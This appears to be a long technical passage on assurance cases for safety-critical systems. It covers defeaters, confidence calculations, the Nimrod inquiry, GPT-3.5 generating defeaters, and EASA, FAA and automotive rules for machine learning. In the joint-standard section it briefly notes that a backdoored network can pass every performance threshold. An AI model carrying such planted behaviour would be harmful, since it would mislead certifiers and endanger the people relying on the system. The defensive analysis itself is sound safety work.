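*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. A doubt can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing. The investigators either dismiss it or turn it into a specific counterclaim with its own supporting argument. If that argument holds, the defeater is sustained, and the developers have to change the case and perhaps the system. If it fails, the defeater is refuted but kept on file for later reviewers who have the same worry.

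Suppose a reviewer of the runway camera thinks the airline's winter figures look low. The team compares the crews' logs with weather reports and finds the mislabelled snow. This sustains the undermining defeater, and the corrected figures sustain the rebutting one as well. The damage is considerable. The test set has only 300 landings on snow, so the failure rate on snow could be as high as 1%. With 4% of landings on snow, the overall rate could be

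$$0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004$$

which is four times the limit. The team tests another 900 landings on snow, again without a failure. The limit on the snow failure rate drops to 0.25%, which brings the overall limit back to about 1 in 10,000.

Another reviewer objects that the test set contains no runways with LED lights. The applicant answers that none of the approved airports has them. This answer, called a second-level defeater because it gives a reason to doubt an objection, refutes the objection until one of those airports installs LED lights. The applicant should therefore record that event as a reason to reopen the question.

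The undercutting defeater is harder to deal with. The airline's records gave a 0.12% chance that the next landing would be of an unseen type. If the camera failed on all such landings, it would exceed its limit twelvefold. The applicant can't simply accept a doubt of this size. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort the risks from unresolved doubts into four classes:

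- A significant risk exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so the developers have to eliminate or mitigate it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- A manageable risk is a class of minor risks whose number and combined severity are below the threshold.
- A negligible risk stays below the threshold even if it occurs many times.

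On the worst-case assumption, the unlisted conditions are a significant risk. Suppose the applicant adds a comparison with satellite navigation that catches 95% of the camera's failures in time for the pilot to take over. The worst case, including failures in familiar conditions, falls to about 0.0065%, within the limit of 0.01%. The remaining doubt is that the comparison may work less well in unfamiliar conditions than in those where the engineers measured it. The applicant can ask the assessor to accept this doubt, and should give the reasons for accepting it and the events that would reopen it.

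### Counting the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case by identifying and resolving defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that confidence in a claim should grow with each defeater eliminated. They write the result as $i|n$, where $n$ is the number of defeaters identified and $i$ the number resolved. The reviewers of the runway camera identified four: unreliable logs, too little snow, LED lights and unlisted conditions. If the assessor has accepted the answers to all but the last, the score is $3|4$.

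This score is not a probability, so $3|4$ does not mean 75% confidence. One unresolved defeater can invalidate the case no matter how many others the team has resolved. A team could also add 96 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report $99|100$ without making the system any safer. If a reviewer then finds a serious new defeater, the score gets slightly worse even though the system hasn't changed and people know more about it. The score is therefore more useful for tracking unfinished work than for deciding whether to approve a product.

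Bloomfield and colleagues represent an eliminative argument by starting with the claim that the system is not safe, then refuting every reason for believing it. The conclusion that the system is safe follows only if the list of reasons is complete.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combine a positive argument with a search for defeaters. They want nearly every step to be deductive, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A step that isn't deductive usually has an unstated condition, which they write down as a "sideclaim".

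For the runway camera, the sideclaim would be that the listed conditions are the only ones that affect the network. Adding it makes the step deductive and turns the undercutting defeater into a direct challenge to a stated claim. The doubt is as large as before, but a reviewer is less likely to overlook it.

A claim counts as unsupported if it has an unresolved doubt attached to it. Everything above it in the argument, including the top claim, also counts as unsupported. Under this rule, the first premise of GE's Innocuity argument would be unsupported, because GE concedes that its list of failures isn't exhaustive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to general-purpose models.

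To be accepted, an assurance case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. In practice, the assessor checks that the developers have refuted every known defeater or shown that its risk is negligible. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence in a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, debate and residual risks.

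The test is strict about known doubts but can't cover doubts that nobody has raised. Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated activation of MCAS and thought they had resolved it. An assessor therefore needs to know who searched for defeaters, how long they spent and what information they had.

Software can do part of the search. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) label each statement in a case with an object, a property and an environment, then translate the case into logical rules. A program checks the rules for contradictions and gaps, such as evidence from a different environment than the one in the claim. They demonstrated this on a drone's assurance case, which was structured around Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. The program can catch a mismatch between two statements, but it can't detect that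 crews mislabel snow.

### The arithmetic of confidence

Even when every known defeater has an answer, some doubt remains about each premise. Suppose ten premises jointly entail a conclusion, and an assessor has 2% doubt about each. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

$$\text{doubt in the conclusion} \le 10 \times 0.02 = 20\%$$

This limit holds however the premises depend on each other. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

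$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If a single cause would make all ten premises false together, the doubt in the conclusion is 2%. To guarantee less than 5% doubt in the conclusion, the assessor would need less than 0.5% doubt about each premise. The assessor also has to add any doubt about the reasoning itself to the doubt from the premises.

Large cases quickly use up this allowance. If each of the ten premises rests on ten others, each with 2% doubt, the doubts add up to 200%, which is useless as a limit. Even if the hundred premises are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer do so for general use, because they always give very low confidence in the top-level claim and largely ignore the structure of the argument.

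Their 2025 method asks why a step has several subclaims. Suppose three subclaims have confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the result depends on the answer:

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
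| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each addresses the same concerns in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so an assessor should spend more time on how the subclaims are related than on whether confidence in one of them should be 85% or 87%. An average suits a claim about the next landing, which will take place in only one set of conditions, but not a claim that the system is safe against every hazard, because confidence in that claim can't exceed confidence in its weakest necessary part.

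### What a number would be useful for

A trustworthy figure for confidence would help show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated only even odds that a system tested for $n$ hours without failure would survive another $n$ hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a way to improve on those odds by starting from confidence in the assurance work.

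Suppose assessors are 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, let $s$ be its chance of surviving $n$ hours of testing, with a constant failure rate. After a clean test, the chance that the system survives another $10n$ hours is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,s^{11}}{0.95 + 0.05\,s}$$

This is at least 96% whatever the value of $s$, so 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin operating a fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year. The first year's record then supports a prediction for the second, when more aircraft are flying.

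The calculation still allows nearly a 4% chance of a catastrophic failure in that first period, which an authority might reject. It also depends on the 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby base such confidence on a nearly complete understanding of the critical components, and they say people consider this infeasible for machine learning. They therefore doubt that learned components qualify, and prefer to surround them with simpler guards that engineers can understand.

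### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in an assurance argument (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016; journal version 2017). Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a similar approach that separates disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages.

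The inventors of these methods had usually presented an example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and looked for implausible results. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the problems included these:

- Most methods are insensitive to one bad subclaim among many. If nineteen subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, for example, the average is still 90.5%.
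- The result can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.
- One method barely reacted to doubt about the hazard list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

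An applicant could exploit any of these weaknesses to hide a serious gap behind a high score. Graydon and Holloway also noted that the inventors had rarely tested their methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the problems come from applying numbers to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first reject any argument with a false or contested claim, so they would not calculate confidence for the arguments with the subclaim at 5% or the hazard list at 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. In the hazard example, this gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They consider the splitting example contrived, because ten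 small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than a single large one.

The reply to the hazard example is convincing. The reply about weak subclaims depends on reviewers noticing them without help from the numbers, and a subclaim at 70% may look true enough to pass. The reply about splitting works only if an author lowers the confidence in each part, and an author who wants approval has reason not to. The complaint about missing experiments remains unanswered, since Bloomfield and Rushby support the 2025 method with reasoning and worked examples.

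They claim, more modestly, that changing the numbers can show where an argument is weak. In one of their examples, an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the method of judging the answers is poor. Checking beforehand that the specification is testable reduces that chance to 13%. They admit that the input probabilities were "plucked from the air", but the exercise shows which part of the testing most needs improvement.

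*Certus* (2025) instead lets a defeater reduce confidence by degrees. It uses fuzzy sets, which allow a statement to belong partly to categories such as high or low confidence. The program checks that the author's formulas obey twelve rules about defeaters before calculating anything. These rules can prevent some absurd results, but they don't show that the rest are accurate.

### The Nimrod safety case

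Confidence calculated from an argument is worth little if the people who wrote the argument had already decided what to conclude. The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct.

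BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to document this.

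The inquiry found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. The duct fire hazard was among those left open. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports it was supposed to check. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, and that the best chance to prevent the accident had been lost.

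Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, each open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. But somebody would have had to apply those rules, and the Nimrod case already had an independent adviser whose job was to notice such problems. The thirty-year record was evidence that such fires were rare, but not that the design was sound.

### Leveson's criticism and the proposed remedies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to interpret ambiguous evidence in their favour, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

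This is a good reason to distrust a case that only its authors have examined, but a weaker reason to prefer a fixed list of objectives, because people following a list can also see what they expect. Boeing's assumptions about pilots, for example, survived a largely prescriptive process. A written argument at least gives critics something definite to challenge, if they have the time, information and authority to do so.

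Most proposed remedies try to create such an opponent. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately and record how they answered them. *Assurance 2.0* also proposes countercases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who operate the equipment.

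An authority could check whether a team searched seriously for defeaters by asking which ones changed the design. If the team recorded fifty defeaters and refuted them all without changing anything, the system may be excellent, but the team more likely chose easy ones.

### How practitioners look for defeaters

Calculated confidence has had little influence on practice. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that they mostly gained confidence through peer review, checklists and discussion of defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the study found doubts about whether nuanced judgements can be "reduced to a number". Nineteen interviews can't show how common each method is, but the findings are consistent with the other surveys and experiments that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, in which few participants were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

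Practitioners have had little guidance on finding defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from ten papers, which together contain six safety arguments, into seven categories. Most of its examples concern small drones.

| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The argument assumes its own conclusion |
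| Context | Someone has configured the battery monitor wrongly |
| Validity of evidence | The training data omit local winds around tall buildings |
| Requirements | No requirement calls for a check of the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversary | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw confuses the obstacle detector |

The categories are useful prompts. A reviewer who applied them to GE's runway system would probably have asked about the missing requirement for distance and the shared weaknesses of the three cameras. But six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new kinds of defeater. Applying some of the labels also takes judgement. Their list of fallacies includes inferring from 100 trouble-free flights that a drone is safe. Those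 flights do provide some evidence, though weak, because they support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate if the conditions stay the same.

The same group later studied how teams should record defeaters. For *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), they reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. Their card has fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the team responded.

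One example card concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would compensate for each other's errors. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them made shared errors worse, and the drone switched between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it. The card reports the problem in 15 of 100 test missions. The team responded by stopping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but not every drone can do this, so the card lists missed aircraft as a residual risk and the defeater as still open.

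The card's entries also need to be read critically. This one lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit, which doesn't follow without knowing how long the rest of the response took. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to a drone and a molecular program, but have not yet tested them with users. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor defeaters and omits serious ones to make the case look robust.

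### Language models as critics

A language model can generate doubts with little human effort and has no professional stake in the product. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 by giving it the claims from two assurance cases, one claim at a time, and asking for defeaters. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters that human analysts had found. The other covered a drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

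The model fully identified more than half of the analysts' 123 defeaters, partly identified more than a third, and missed 17. Some of those it missed required knowledge of the system, and some questioned an unstated assumption. For example, the CERN analysts had asked whether the case relied on monitoring the right signal, but the model's output assumed that it did. For the drone, the model also generated five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked, such as extra battery use while dodging attacks by birds.

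GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so these figures probably understate what they can find. But the figures may overstate GPT-3.5's own ability, because CERN's defeaters were already public and could have been in its training data. Gohar and Lutz don't report what share of the model's suggestions were useful, although they mention redundant and far-fetched ones. An analyst who has to read a hundred poor suggestions to find five good ones may save little time.

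Reviewers of a case have to generate defeaters and judge whether the evidence answers each one. Gohar and Lutz left the second task for future work, so their results support giving a model's suggestions to human reviewers, but not letting the model approve a case. Preferably, the reviewers would see those suggestions only after making their own list, so that the model's ideas don't limit theirs.

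### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Leveson complained in 2011 that the literature on safety cases consisted mostly of opinions and instructions, with hardly any data on whether safety cases work. For a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. The report is a useful account of how assurance cases might help, but literature and interviews can't measure how many accidents assurance cases prevent.

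Accident records don't establish whether assurance cases improve safety. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement could have several causes. Airliners became very safe mostly without explicit assurance cases for their software, so such cases aren't necessary for safety in a mature field, but they might still help with machine learning systems.

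Catastrophic accidents are too rare for researchers to directly compare projects with and without assurance cases. Researchers could instead plant known flaws in realistic designs, give some reviewers an explicit argument and others the usual certification documents, and count how many flaws each group finds. This would test whether the argument helps people notice mistakes, which is the main benefit its supporters claim. The same method could test defeater cards, confidence scores and language models, each of which could distract reviewers as easily as help them.

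## How regulators apply the two paradigms to learned systems

Authorities can't put off decisions until such experiments are done, because manufacturers already want approval for learned systems. In aviation, EASA began by writing general objectives for machine learning, while the FAA began with individual projects and intends to generalise from them. Both started with functions whose failure would do little harm. Makers of cars and machinery work under other standards and laws, some of which require an explicit safety case.

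### EASA's learning assurance

EASA published its first plan for AI in 2020 and the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024. The paper isn't a regulation, but EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a particular issue.

EASA (2026) sorts applications into three levels by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or make a decision. A Level 2 system takes some decisions or actions itself while a person oversees it, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DALs, so a Level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still need a high DAL if following wrong advice would be dangerous.

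Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned work to build confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances. EASA groups learning assurance with explainability and data recording under the heading of AI assurance. Explainability during development and after operation is meant to help engineers and investigators work out why the model behaved as it did. Data recording is meant to let the applicant monitor the system in service and help investigators reconstruct an accident. EASA covers explanations for pilots under human factors.

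### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from requirements through design to code, and the right side climbs back through tests at each level. EASA adds another V for the data and the training, which makes a W:

1. Requirements: engineers write the learned component's requirements, define its ODD and check that both are right.
2. Data management: they collect, label and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
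3. Learning process management: they choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of performance.
4. Training: they fit the weights and compare candidate models on the validation set.
5. Learning process verification: they evaluate the chosen model on the test set and examine how well it generalises.
6. Implementation: they convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft.
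7. Verification of the converted model: they check that conversion has not degraded its behaviour, and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. Independent verification of data and learning: they confirm that the data and the training were sound throughout.
9. Requirements verification: they test the integrated component against the requirements from the first step.

The middle peak of the W comes after step 5, when the engineers have a verified model but not yet a product. EASA expects them to repeat parts of the process several times.

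Much of the detail concerns the first two steps. EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the ODD of its learned component. For example, an airline might land in snow but use its runway camera only on dry runways. The component's ODD can also include factors that matter only to the network, such as the amount of image blur caused by vibration. Engineers may occasionally train on a wider range of conditions than the aircraft will meet, if this improves the model.

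The applicant must also write requirements for the data, covering their origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness. The test data should be independent of the training data, but EASA expects to relax this for less critical systems and perhaps allow some overlap. Overlap can make the measured error rate lower than the true rate. If a network has memorised 10% of the test images and makes errors on 3% of new ones, its measured error rate will be 2.7%. With a 50% overlap, it will be 1.5%, half the true rate.

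EASA's approach is close to that of DO-178C. EASA sets the objectives and suggests ways of meeting them, and the applicant describes its process in a learning assurance plan, which should cover every learning assurance objective. One of these objectives, on generalisation, calls for mathematical bounds that are hard to make useful for large networks.

EASA also wants a complete set of requirements for the learned component. According to its 2026 conference paper, however, engineers may find it difficult to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully by refining system requirements. Validating the written requirements can't by itself solve this problem, because reviewers may have only the examples to compare them with.

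### The limit on criticality

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at DAL A or B and use supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. EASA set these limits because there is a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance methods for more critical uses. GE's runway system would be ineligible because it is at DAL A.

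An applicant also cannot lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA's caution is reasonable given how little evidence the published arguments contain, but it also delays the experience that would justify relaxing the limit.

The same DAL can cover failures of different severity on different aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a failure that would require DAL A on a large passenger aircraft may require only DAL C on many small ones. A rule that allows networks only up to DAL C could therefore admit one whose failure might destroy a light aircraft. The safety assessment for such a network needs to state the effect of a failure as well as the DAL.

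### From guidance to rules in Europe

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step in turning the guidance into rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act covers aviation mainly by amending the EU's aviation regulation, so EASA has to translate those requirements into aviation rules.

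The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, including by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA still intends to limit criticality at first and to bar safety-related systems from learning continuously in service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

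Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. On 3 June, EASA (2026) had released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge.

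Before the rules are final, EASA can approve a system by attaching special conditions to a project. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. No such approval appears in EASA's September list of its recent work.

### The FAA's route through individual projects

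The FAA began examining learned systems in about 2021 or 2022 and published a roadmap in 2024. It prefers existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and wants to start with narrow, less critical uses. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Early approvals will be for fixed models. When existing guidance doesn't cover an issue in a project, the FAA and the applicant record their solution in an issue paper, which has much the same role as EASA's Certification Review Item.

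Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, took this route with a function that recommends a cruise level, the altitude for the main part of a flight. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins chose a low-risk function so that both sides could concentrate on what evidence a network needs.

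Collins first sent the FAA a description of the network, its intended use and its ODD. The company also explained where the data came from and how it had prepared the data and trained the network. Finally, it supplied test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was only one part of the software, but the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements for that reason.

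This shows that an authority can agree on how to approve a neural network within the existing rules. It is weak evidence about harder cases, because the conventional algorithm supplies a reference answer and a bad recommendation has only a minor effect. The account by Bezzecchi and colleagues also comes partly from the applicant, since one of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.

Another drawback of approving projects individually is that later applicants can learn from an agreement only if they know what it contains. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore want both authorities to publish more detailed expectations for common uses of machine learning.

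### What the FAA wants to know about a model

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The invented examples below are for a network that recommends cruise levels.

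| Characteristic | What it means | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the answers in the development data | The recommendation matches the original algorithm's in 99% of the recorded cases |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its ODD | Inside the ODD, it recommends only levels the aircraft can reach; outside, the system shows no recommendation |
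| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions in use | Following the advice costs on average no more than 0.5% extra fuel |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The test supports the fuel limit with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 0.1% change in weight never moves the recommendation by more than one level |
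| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Every permitted band of weight and temperature contains examples |

These requirements make the FAA's approach outcome-based because they call for measuring the model that will fly, so a well-documented training process can't compensate for a poor result. The numbers would also have revealed the missing tolerance in GE's runway system.

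Most of the list concerns Correctness. Data completeness contributes to Intent, but only for inputs that somebody has already identified. If the designers forgot that air traffic control closes some levels at certain times, the data could cover every band of weight and temperature and still omit the closures. No item on the list directly covers missing requirements, so the applicant has to check for them in the ordinary system development process.

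### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The two authorities may eventually accept the same standard, as they do with DO-178C. In 2019, EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its standard is designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee began with a 2021 statement of concerns, in which it concluded that existing standards were not designed for requirements expressed as data.

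SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers aircraft and air traffic systems. According to a presentation to the FAA, its first issue is limited to supervised models that no longer learn in service, up to DAL C. The committee could not agree on guidance for DAL A or B. It also left out information security and human factors, so an applicant who follows this issue will still need a separate argument about planted behaviour.

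The draft uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. Its unit of approval is the machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Treating these as one item prevents a team from verifying a network carefully but overlooking the program that crops its images. The draft sets objectives for requirements, data, model design, validation, verification and implementation, with more objectives when a failure would have more severe effects. Validation includes checking that the constituent's requirements are correct and complete.

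Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model. In its presentation, the committee calls the approach performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds". That definition is too narrow, because a network with a backdoor can pass every threshold. The FAA's preferred measurements also depend on the development process, because a measured error rate means little unless someone can show that the developers kept the test data separate from the training data.

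EASA's main concern was timing, because it needed the standard for its own rulemaking. The committee had about 1,800 comments to resolve from a ballot that ended in April 2025, and EUROCAE opened another consultation that August. EASA's proposal in November referred to the draft because there was no published standard. The committee's publication target slipped from June 2026 to the third quarter of that year. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. No announcement of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

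The first applicants may also have no worked examples to follow. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish a report on use cases at about the same time as the standard, but EUROCAE now lists the report's target date as June 2027.

### Certifying networks under existing standards

Some researchers have tried to show compliance without waiting for a new standard. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argued that a learned system could meet all the existing objectives at DAL D, given certain assumptions about how engineers develop it.

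DAL D makes this possible because it omits the objectives that suit a network worst, such as structural coverage and checking the code against detailed requirements. The remaining objectives need some reinterpretation because developers have to control the datasets as carefully as ordinary design documents.

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues tried to reach DAL C with a system that detects and reads airport signs. A single network at DAL C would face difficult objectives that DAL D omits, so they used two dissimilar networks and added data management techniques specific to machine learning. Aviation's guidelines for system development allow two sufficiently independent items at DAL D to provide a function at DAL C, so each network can stay at DAL D. The design avoids the difficult objectives but does not show how a network could meet them.

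Its weak point is the assumption that the two networks fail independently. DALs don't guarantee failure rates, but the FAA's limit for a major failure, about one in 100,000 hours, is a rough benchmark. If each network fails once in 1,000 hours, the applicant would need to show that the two share no more than 1% of their failures to meet that limit.

EASA will not lower a network's assurance level, which may also rule out this design in Europe, depending on how strictly the agency applies that policy to redundant components.

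Since then, the Collins agreement has provided an example at DAL D that an authority accepted. The draft joint standard offers a direct route to DAL C, with objectives written for data and models. At DAL A, GE's templates are still a research exercise with little supporting evidence.

EUROCAE also has a group working on a simpler software standard for lower-risk aircraft, including drones. The group wants its standard to satisfy the criteria that EASA and the FAA have agreed on for alternative methods of development assurance. It is also considering how developers could use AI in these aircraft. Such a standard might suit a small drone company better than DO-178C, which EUROCAE says many newcomers find hard to interpret.

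### Road vehicles

The car industry divides the problem among several standards. Suppose a car's network fails to recognise a pedestrian behind a large umbrella because the training data contained few umbrellas.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers analyse the hazards, assign an integrity level from A to D and use tables of recommended methods for each level. D is the strictest level, unlike in aviation. The standard requires a safety case, although it also prescribes much of the work behind that case. It largely assumes that the intended function is already safe, so it deals poorly with the umbrella example, where the network may be running exactly as its developers built it.

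ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers hazards from inadequate specifications, limits of a function's performance and foreseeable misuse. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets criteria they have justified. The standard treats incomplete requirements as a normal source of danger. The evidence is still hard to obtain, as Patel and Jung found when they counted whole recordings instead of single frames.

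ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, applies both standards to AI. Burton, who described the semantic gap, led the group that wrote it. The specification calls for an assurance argument that connects the vehicle's safety requirements to requirements on the model and its data. In the umbrella example, the developers would have to explain how they chose the kinds of pedestrian in the dataset and what the rest of the car does if the network misses a pedestrian. A publicly available specification needs less agreement than a full ISO standard and can be published sooner.

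UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, goes furthest towards approval by argument. It requires a safety case for an autonomous product but sets no general pass mark for the product's performance. The case must address the standard's long lists of topics and known pitfalls, though developers can depart from some items if they explain why. An independent assessor reviews the case, and developers must define indicators that would reveal if a claim in the case is false once the product is in service.

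These lists are meant to keep an author from overlooking something. They work like the defeater categories that Gohar and colleagues compiled, and both may miss a new kind of hazard. Compliance with UL 4600 is also generally voluntary. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so they don't need an authority to accept the safety case before sale.

### Machinery and the EU AI Act

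The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, is fairly outcome-based because it sets essential health and safety requirements. Compliance is more prescriptive in practice, since manufacturers usually show that they have met these requirements by following harmonised standards, which are often detailed.

The regulation has stricter rules for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An outside body must assess them, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. The wording doesn't make clear whether a network counts as self-evolving once its weights are fixed. This matters because a frozen network that stops a robot when someone comes near poses most of the assurance problems described so far.

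Some requirements for machines that use learned systems limit the harm from unknown behaviour. For example, a robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Engineers could enforce this with a fence or an independent position monitor, without understanding the neural network. But the boundary doesn't protect someone who is supposed to be inside it, so the manufacturer still needs requirements for detecting people.

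The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI safety component as high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The component's provider must manage risks, document the design, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act also requires datasets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Requirements can still be incomplete when the dataset is complete. For example, a dataset could contain every kind of worker in a factory while the specification omits how soon the robot must stop.

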